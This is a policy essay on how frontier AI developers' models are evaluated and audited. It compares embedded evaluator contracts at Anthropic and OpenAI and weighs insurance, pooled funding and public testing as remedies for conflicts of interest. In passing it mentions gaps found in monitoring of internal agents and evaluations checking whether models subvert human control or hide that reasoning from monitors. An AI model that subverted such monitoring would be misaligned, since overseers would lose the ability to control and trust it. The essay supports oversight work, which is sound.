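
A developer can also build tests into the platform where people train models or build products with them. This is the main argument for letting a developer own testing tools, as OpenAI has done by buying Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications. Engineers will run a safety test on every new version if it takes one command, but probably only once, before a big release, if they have to commission an outside firm.

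*Frontier AI Auditing* lends some support to keeping evaluators close to developers. AI systems change so often that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. The paper recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically once an assumption fails. Periodic reviews would cover things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated monitoring would continuously track whatever changes fastest. It has to run on the developer's own systems, and the developer's engineers will have to help maintain it.

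Convenience probably does make testing more frequent, but frequent tests give false comfort if they miss problems. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents was fully integrated, yet two visitors found serious gaps in it within three weeks. So developers should run the routine tests, and outsiders should check the quality of those tests. Transluce will do roughly that at OpenAI, examining the quality and coverage of the company's alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour such as deception.

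Goodfire's role at OpenAI shows where working closely with a developer starts to conflict with evaluating its models. Goodfire's researchers will use the firm's own software to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. This may well make the models safer, but a firm that has fixed a model is badly placed to judge whether it is safe, because it would be assessing its own work.

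### Safeguards in place of a wall

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now leads the auditing institute AVERI, was the lead author of the January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing*. The more than forty other authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would carry out the kind of work it recommends. Dean Ball and a member of Fathom, both supporters of licensing, are also authors, although authorship did not commit anyone to every claim. Like supporters of separation, *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for independent auditors, but it starts from what an auditor needs to see.

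The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speak mainly about particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | Best existing practice; recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| 2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
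| 3 | Take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's embedded work at Anthropic probably comes close to level 2. Transluce's review at OpenAI examines one part of the company's testing in depth but is not meant to cover the whole company.

The levels describe how much an auditor has verified, and a developer's own safety team could in principle verify more than any outsider. So the paper proposes separate rules on independence. Lead auditors may hold no direct equity in the company they audit. Auditors must disclose financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement should stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction, must wait out a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on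 ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee them under government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation.

These rules would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a ban on direct equity, like the one in the FRONTIER Act's audit clause, would not cover a third company, such as a cloud provider, that owns stakes in both the developer and the evaluator. Disclosing those stakes would at least let readers discount the evaluator's report.

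The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes the AEF-1 standard, also relies on disclosure. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises a final report that uses the standard to document the conditions its staff worked under. Transluce will list the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can then tell a clean result from one that merely lacks evidence. OpenAI still decides on each request, but it has to expect refusals to become public.

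AVERI has also tried to reduce the need for trust by technical means. It tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google never saw, without seeing the model's inner workings. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the procedure. AVERI and Google both approved the test code, and the hardware supplied proof that it was running only that code. The encrypted questions and the model then entered a sealed computing environment at Google. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

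If this method spreads, it will weaken one argument for closeness, because an evaluator could run a confidential test without the developer having to trust the evaluator's staff. The method suits questions whose answers an evaluator can grade. It would not help an assessor interview engineers or find out why nobody acted on an alarm. It also does not determine who learns the result. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini.

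### The Anthropic and OpenAI terms

The embedded arrangements of late 2026 replaced much more restrictive contracts. OpenAI's 2025 post includes excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. Assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI treated both the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreements as confidential, so assessors could not freely tell readers how tightly it controlled their work.

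Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. OpenAI's four agreements followed in November. The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI compare as follows:

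| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Under way by October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Most internal tools, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods, including training data and unreleased models | A handful of models, with selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
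| Staff | May share information much as they would with a colleague | OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may speak to; Apollo can suggest people | OpenAI provides researchers to give context |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent proof, for what employees tell it | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
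| Right to comment on redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain their effect on its conclusions | Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR has the best terms in almost every row. Excluding model architecture matters because a model's design can affect how easily anyone can monitor it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but that it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR also protects Anthropic's secrets through functional separation within its own staff. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

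Anthropic does not offer these terms to every evaluator. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR is so far the only one in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but may publish without permission. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. The prospect of promotion gives an evaluator a reason not to displease the company that decides on it, though SecureBio may be scrupulous.

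OpenAI has agreed different terms with each of its assessors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR will set its own priorities within that run, according to thezvi, who cites OpenAI's announcement. The agreement on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring is only preliminary, because the two sides have not settled its scope.

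Payment arrangements also vary. METR refuses developers' money, while Apollo generally charges for its work. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and lend them devices and a workspace. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined it, and that no payment depended on the result. Even without a fee, Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which may be the ones that pose the greatest risk inside the company.

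The complete Transluce report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI describes as independent. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. This safeguard works if the committee is willing to overrule executives. The public will see only the redacted report, so it will have to trust that the committee is willing to do so.

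Developers have their most reasonable case on delay, because an evaluator that published an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked for time to fix findings before publication, as one of seven principles for outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods, and OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication. METR and Redwood finished their summer review on 11 August and published on 22 October, more than ten weeks later. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The two nonprofits could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they expect more openness next time. A ten-week delay does little harm if the flaw is in an old monitoring system, but more if the finding concerns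 a model that the company releases in the meantime.

These contracts differ from a legal duty mainly in how they can end. Transluce's work at OpenAI ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months. OpenAI and Transluce intend a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access, but have not finalised the details. OpenAI can drop a troublesome assessor by letting the agreement expire. METR's place at Anthropic seems less temporary, but Anthropic created it voluntarily and no law obliges the company to keep METR there. Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners, whom regulators station inside large banks and the banks can't ask to leave, but it concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

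### Talking to employees

Employees often know about problems that never reach a report, so rules on whom an assessor may speak to affect the rest of its work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees show assessors their blind spots. At OpenAI, if somebody who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, so that person can't raise a concern with Apollo privately. According to Von Arx, none of OpenAI's assessors can read Slack, the messaging service staff use to discuss their work.

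OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors may also ask to talk to people who are not on the list. The attestation rule has some justification, because a casual remark may be wrong, but the company whose conduct is in question decides whether to confirm it.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 has made these limits more contentious. The three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason was that they had shared information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. All three have since criticised the terms for embedded assessors. They argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to conceal what it wants to, and that it retreats from the "employee-like" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman,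 promised in September.

One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. Altman had already promised the auditors far more, so Balesni asked colleagues why the negotiations were happening. He says nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks, and people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the three researchers shared and what they had permission to share. But the terms the researchers criticise are public, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may also discourage candour, because employees who are unsure what they may tell an assessor now have a good reason to say less.

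### The White House accord

OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed in September 2026 along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said the signatories had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The companies will therefore choose auditors before anyone has settled the standards.

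Either an auditor or an evaluator satisfies the accord's pledge, although the two do different jobs. thezvi accepts that OpenAI's four pilots may satisfy the accord, but points out that none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check is the core of an audit, so the pilots fall short if the White House means an auditor. If an evaluator is enough, OpenAI may have met the deadline six weeks early.

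The accord also does not define "independent". It does not settle whether a signatory's cloud provider may own part of the auditor, whether the auditor may sell the signatory other services, or how large a fee is too large. Each company can apply its own definition. Anthropic's is fairly demanding on paper, since it excludes evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

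However, a test of financial dependence can produce odd results. Accenture might pass even though it promotes Anthropic's tools as part of its business, because even a valuable contract with Anthropic is probably a small part of its revenue. A small nonprofit might fail because it needs free access to a developer's models for most of its research. The companies could reasonably disagree about which of the two is more independent, and the accord gives the government no agreed basis for settling the disagreement.

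### Scope, time and the next invitation

METR has stated that it took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, so money was not the problem. Two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit first spent two days on site at OpenAI, and the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. This account comes from *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report acknowledges have significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong.

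This is strong evidence for the view that evaluators' access matters more than their separation from developers. Cutting every financial tie between METR and OpenAI would not have given the investigators more than six days. It is equally strong evidence for a law that sets the terms of access, because OpenAI decided how long they could stay.

Longer stays will allow more thorough work. Apollo will test four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are useful because Apollo might disprove one, which would be hard to do with a promise to act responsibly. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine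 as an essential part of the agreement. If OpenAI withholds the logs for one period of internal use, Apollo can tell readers that its conclusion about the third claim does not cover that period.

But a developer that agrees the claims with its evaluator in advance also influences what the evaluator leaves unexamined. METR proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee, and envisaged a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the assessment it has agreed with METR is narrower. The assessment would not cover a problem in a smaller training run, however freely METR works within the largest one.

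Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The contracts cover access in detail but include much less about what a developer must do with a bad result. After the summer review, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. The two nonprofits had not verified the patches when they published, and they would need OpenAI's permission to do so.

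## The case against letting developers choose and pay

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to review its monitoring, and OpenAI will decide whether to invite them again. The FRONTIER Act would change this less than its independence rules suggest, because a very large developer would still choose its verifier from the licensed firms and pay it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* treats this as a key flaw in the plans for licensed verifiers. Critics who make this argument don't object to separate ownership, but they expect little from it because an evaluator with no shareholders in the AI industry still has to keep its clients.

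### Why evaluators would compete to be lenient

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member, has heard evaluators admit, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). She wonders what they avoid saying as a result.

Developers would like as little oversight as possible. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares them to builders, who would save money on fire precautions if they could. Builders' customers push back because they don't want to own a building that burns down. AI customers have less reason to, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. So a licensed verifier that wants to stay in business will apply the minimum rules the government has set and compete on speed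 and price. This can happen without bribery, because a verifier that insists on three more weeks of testing loses the contract to one that doesn't.

Some developers may prefer a strict evaluator, because approval from a lenient one does little to earn public trust. Anthropic's decision to give METR its widest access fits this. But the preference probably weakens once the law makes every developer buy an assessment, including those that only want the certificate. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they commission an assessment just to meet a legal requirement.

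Licensing is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom, since a lenient verifier would lose its licence. This works only if the government notices the leniency, and disasters may be too rare to reveal it. If a verifier leniently approved three clients, and each approval carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per year, it would operate for more than 30 years on average before one happened. Penalties can also be trivial. Scholl notes that an accounting firm that had audited FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, was fined just $745,000.

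The licensor therefore has to re-examine verifiers' work even when nothing has gone wrong. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that evaluators share their results so that others in the field can judge the quality of the work. That would be an easy way to catch poor work, although redactions would limit what they could check.

### The same fee under two arrangements

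In a hypothetical market, five developers each need an assessment every six months, and five equally skilled evaluators each charge $2 million per assessment, of which $500,000 is profit. One evaluator finds a serious flaw in its client's model. The client will need four more assessments over the next two years, so the evaluator would lose $2 million in profit if the client chose another firm for them.

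When the developer chooses its evaluator, an evaluator that finds a flaw might put its chance of keeping the client at 90 per cent if it buries the flaw and 40 per cent if it reports it. At $500,000 profit per assessment, its expected profit from the next four is 0.9 × 4 × $500,000, or $1.8 million, if it buries the flaw and $800,000 if it reports it. If a licensor has a 30 per cent chance of catching the buried flaw and would then revoke the evaluator's licence at once, the expected profit from burying it is still $1.26 million. The licensor would have to catch about 56 per cent of buried flaws before reporting became more profitable.

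Suppose instead that the developers pay the same fees into a pool, and its administrator draws an evaluator at random for each of the twenty assessments. Each evaluator can expect four of them, worth $2 million in profit, whatever it reports.

| Arrangement | Expected profit if it buries the flaw | Expected profit if it reports the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, no checks | $1.8 million | $0.8 million |
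| Developer chooses, 30% chance of losing the licence | $1.26 million | $0.8 million |
| Random draw, no checks | $2 million | $2 million |
| Random draw, 30% chance of removal from the draw | $1.4 million | $2 million |

If evaluators are assigned at random and nobody checks their work, an evaluator loses nothing by being either honest or careless, so somebody still has to inspect the work. A 30 per cent detection rate, which is too low to deter poor work when the developer chooses the evaluator, is high enough when assignment is random. The exact figures depend on the assumptions. For example, an evaluator with many clients would lose more if its licence were revoked, so a lower detection rate might deter it.

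### Four remedies

Critics have proposed several ways to weaken the developer's hold over its evaluator:

| Remedy | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who loses from a wrong judgement, besides the victims | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer, though the developer picks the insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, up to the policy limit | Insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes |
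| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers jointly, perhaps with donors or governments | The evaluator, if the fund stops using it | Contributors can starve the fund |
| Public assignment | A public body | The developer at a set fee, or a fund | The evaluator, if the body stops assigning it work | The body must recognise good work |
| Public testing | The government, which does the testing itself | Taxpayers | Officials, politically | Budgets and access can disappear |

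### Insurance: putting capital behind the judgement

If the law required developers to carry liability insurance, an insurer would have to examine a developer, or hire someone to, before setting a premium. As AI Frontiers explains, an insurer that underestimates the risk pays more in claims, and one that overestimates the risk loses the customer. The insurer's capital stays exposed for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep monitoring the developer and can make continued cover depend on fixing problems. American car insurers already fund safety ratings through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety because they need accurate ratings. A developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would protect a lenient verifier from almost all lawsuits.

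Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company has less reason to prevent a loss that someone else will pay for. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' inspections and conditions outweigh this effect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks and could gain from a mandate, although it did not fund the research.

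Trout thinks a badly designed insurance mandate would achieve very little. If the law required about $100 million of cover against all sorts of harm and allowed exclusions, insurers would exclude catastrophes. The biggest technology companies would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent. Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophic risks, with no captives and no exclusions for dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure.

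Nobody currently sells such a policy. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at a premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

Insurers are pulling back from covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from a Washington think tank, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. OpenAI's cover is reportedly capped at about $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds. Insurers have little data on how often AI causes losses or how large those losses are. Thousands of customers may also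 rely on the same model, so a single failure could produce thousands of claims at once, and insurers can't spread that risk across customers.

Trout proposes that the government press developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own, as American nuclear operators did. If they refused, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly. Some evidence supports mutuals, since they feature in nearly all the best-known cases of insurers successfully acting as regulators. This is partly because members who share the cost of each other's accidents watch each other closely. AI developers could also lend the mutual their engineers.

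But such a mutual would belong to the companies it evaluates, which structural separation forbids. The conflict of interest would be milder than if one developer owned it, since developers would not want to pay for a rival's recklessness. They might still agree to go easy on a risk that all of them were taking. A joint scheme run by outside insurers would avoid the ownership problem, but Trout expects it to charge more and to invest less in preventing losses.

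The history of cyber insurance is the main evidence on whether insurers can cope without good data, but the two sides interpret it differently. LawAI, a legal research institute, says insurers struggled early on because companies hid attacks, most kinds of which no law required them to report. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, draw a sceptical lesson for AI from this history, while Trout replies that insurers have priced cyber risk fairly well overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet claims across the cyber insurance industry came to only 32.4 per cent of premiums that year.

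That figure shows that insurers charged enough, not that they made their customers more secure. Trout concedes that insurers will struggle to price the technological risk of a particular AI company. Premiums might then depend mostly on a company's size and the sectors it serves. They would discourage growth in risky areas, but a careless developer could pay much the same as a careful one of similar size. Insurers could still make cover conditional on specific safeguards, as cyber insurers do when they require staff to log in with more than a password.

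An insurer that can't tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen will need to hire an evaluator that can. CSIS therefore wants governments to license independent verifiers, so that insurers know what they are insuring, and to build a national database of AI incidents. AI Frontiers presents insurance as an alternative to licensed verifiers, but CSIS seems right that insurance depends on something like them. Insurance would still change the evaluator's client from the developer to an insurer, which loses money when a report is too favorable.

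An insurer's interests as the client would still differ from the public's, because it wants to reduce its payouts, and preventing harm is only one way to do that. It could also help its customer avoid liability, for example by encouraging it to destroy records that prove negligence. Trout considers this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail. In AI, an insurer might advise a developer not to commission a written report on a suspected danger. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless, would remove much of the reason for such advice.

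Some disasters would cause more damage than any insurance policy could cover. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money as collateral against a defined disaster and earn regular payments from the developer in the meantime. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes making the government the insurer of last resort and charging developers a fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Because developers would pay before training, the fee could influence them even if a catastrophe left nobody able to pay compensation, but it would be based on guesses about events that have never happened.

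### A common pot

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay evaluators. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025, they estimated that this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would administer the fund, set eligibility rules and rotate evaluators so that none spent too long with one developer. Evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

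Siegel-Singh also supports pooling, with contributions from governments as well as companies. Anthropic (2026) endorses pooled or government funding in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, and names evaluator shopping as a risk. But the framework would begin by requiring each developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator, so developers could choose their own until something better existed. Three months after publishing it, Anthropic chose Accenture as an evaluator.

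Developers might stop paying into a voluntary fund. If five companies contributed equally, any of them could cut the fund's income by a fifth by leaving, and the administrator would know this when choosing that company's evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the initial funding, which would give the industry influence over the fund from the start. A compulsory levy would be much safer, especially if the law fixed the rate for several years and kept contributors off the committee that picks evaluators.

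Under the proposed formula, developers that rent their computers from cloud providers could pay far less than a rival that builds data centres, because they may have little capital spending of their own. A levy on total computing costs would treat them more equally.

Even a rich fund can't make a developer open its records. The fund could choose an excellent evaluator and pay it for six months, but the developer could still allow only six days on site. Pooling would also be awkward for METR, which refuses developers' money and would have to decide whether money from the fund still counts as theirs.

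### Assignment by a public body

A public agency could choose the evaluator while the developer still paid, provided the agency set the fee. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested a version of this. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign the highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

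Scholl objects that random assignment removes the incentive to compete, which was supposed to make private verifiers improve the science of testing. This is a fair criticism of a simple lottery, but an agency could send more work to evaluators with better records, so that they competed for its good opinion. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues write in *Public vs Private Bodies* that auditors selected by the company they audit tend to be lenient in order to win the next contract, while those appointed by a public body have a reason to show quality. They add that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts anyway, for instance because they also sell consulting.

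The arrangement then depends on the ratings. Rigorous public reasoning is a sensible criterion, but an evaluator can reason rigorously about an easy test. To rate the choice of tests as well, the agency would need staff who understood what a better evaluator would have tried. A licensing office needs the same expertise to detect leniency, although the invented example suggests that an agency in charge of selection could manage with less of it.

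The small number of evaluators is a more immediate obstacle. A lottery could not sensibly send SecureBio, which specialises in biology, to check how a company monitors its coding agents. If the agency drew only from evaluators with the right specialism, it might have just one or two to choose from, and the developer could guess the result. Public assignment would still be worthwhile because it would deny the developer a veto, but random selection would add little until there were more evaluators.

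### Testing by public institutes

A government that tests models itself doesn't need to worry about evaluators competing for clients. Stein and colleagues studied who does the checking in nine regimes, most of them American, including aircraft safety, nuclear cybersecurity, radio devices, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the checking where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market. Private auditors did most of the checking where many firms made products with well-understood risks, as with radio devices.

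They recommend dividing AI assessments on similar lines. Public bodies should be directly involved in testing for critical risks when the tests require access to the model's internals or extensive tools built around it. Private firms under public oversight could audit governance and security, and run simpler tests that only involve asking a model questions. People who don't depend on a developer's fee would therefore do some of the most sensitive work, and governments would not have to do everything.

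The study describes how countries have arranged auditing, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure whether the arrangements work or establish what causes them. Aviation regulators may do more checking because the risks are severe, or political history may be part of the reason. The recommendation is a reasonable inference from precedent, but the nine cases can't show that public testing would catch dangerous models more often than private testing.

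Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the US would also need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing, with up to a dozen auditors collecting evidence on a single threat. They call these figures rough, and the present need is probably greater because they scaled them to the American generative AI industry in 2024, when it was worth $25 billion. Many of the staff would have to be technical specialists, as on the US Food and Drug Administration's audit teams, where more than 70 per cent are. Governments would be competing with METR and the developers for the same small pool of specialists.

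A government institute can lose political support faster than it can recruit staff. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the Trump administration reorganised CAISI, and that industry sources told The New York Times it had been "sidelined". The FRONTIER Act then dropped the CAISI funding proposed in its June draft. An evaluator that answers to ministers does not depend on developers for money, but it is still subject to a government that wants its national champions to release models quickly.

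In May 2026 CAISI extended its voluntary agreements beyond Anthropic and OpenAI to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway points out that CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and doubts that its evaluations are free of industry influence. Because CAISI can't compel companies to cooperate, it has the same reason as a private evaluator to stay on good terms with them.

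Hatheway would rather have a network of independent institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and a mix of public and philanthropic money. Having several funders would make it harder for any one government or donor to silence them. But these institutes would also need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, unless a law gave them that right.

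## Whether payment and ownership change what evaluators report

Critics of letting developers pay their evaluators assume that an evaluator will soften its findings to keep a client. This is hard to check directly for AI, since nobody has a list of the dangerous flaws that evaluators should have found. Evaluations in older fields are easier to check. A second inspector can repeat a pollution reading, and a company with a good credit rating either repays its debts or defaults.

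### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly outside audit. The auditor measures the plant's pollution in three seasons of the year and reports to the plant and the state regulator. An auditor that files false reports can lose its certificate, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chooses and pays its auditor. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

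Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They put a random half of the plants under a new arrangement, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
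- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also commissioned surprise repeat readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported 7 per cent of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, as above the legal limit, compared with 59 per cent in the repeat readings. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

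The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. It did not end them, and suspiciously many particulate readings still fell just under the limit. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms signing up.

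Plants also polluted less once their auditors became more truthful. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because water pollution fell. The fall in air pollution and the rise in the share of readings within the legal limits were both too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. Part of the average fall comes from a few extreme readings at plants under the old arrangement, and capping such readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

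The trial cannot show how much of this came from payment. Every plant under the new arrangement got random assignment, pooled pay and repeat readings together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues expect some of the changes to do little alone. For example, if auditors got a flat fee from a pool but plants could still pick their auditors, plants could still look for a lenient one. The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, so its separate effect can be roughly estimated. Reported pollution at the plants under the new arrangement fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus started. That suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, although something else could have changed at the same time.

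The Gujarat trial combined pooled fees with repeated tests, so an AI fund that pooled fees without repeating any tests would copy only part of what worked. The Gujarat pool also included money raised for the study, so the trial provides little evidence about a pool funded entirely by the inspected companies.

Separate ownership did not prevent the false reports. Under the old arrangement, the auditors were outside firms and still misreported more than a quarter of their readings in their clients' favour.

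### Who pays for credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for corporate bond ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P, often for ratings of the same bond.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and the difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers. S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20 per cent of a rating category, enough to save a typical issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. They rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to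 gain from a better rating.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same two switches and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. After the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that investors paid. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer should give the agency more private information about the company, which is close to the argument for embedding evaluators inside AI developers.

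An agency might both learn more from a paying client and rate it more generously. Better information alone does not easily explain why ratings rose only where the agency or the issuer had the most at stake, unless analysts also worked harder on the bonds that brought in more money. But the disagreement shows why a gap between the findings of a paid evaluator and an unpaid one proves little until someone can check which was right.

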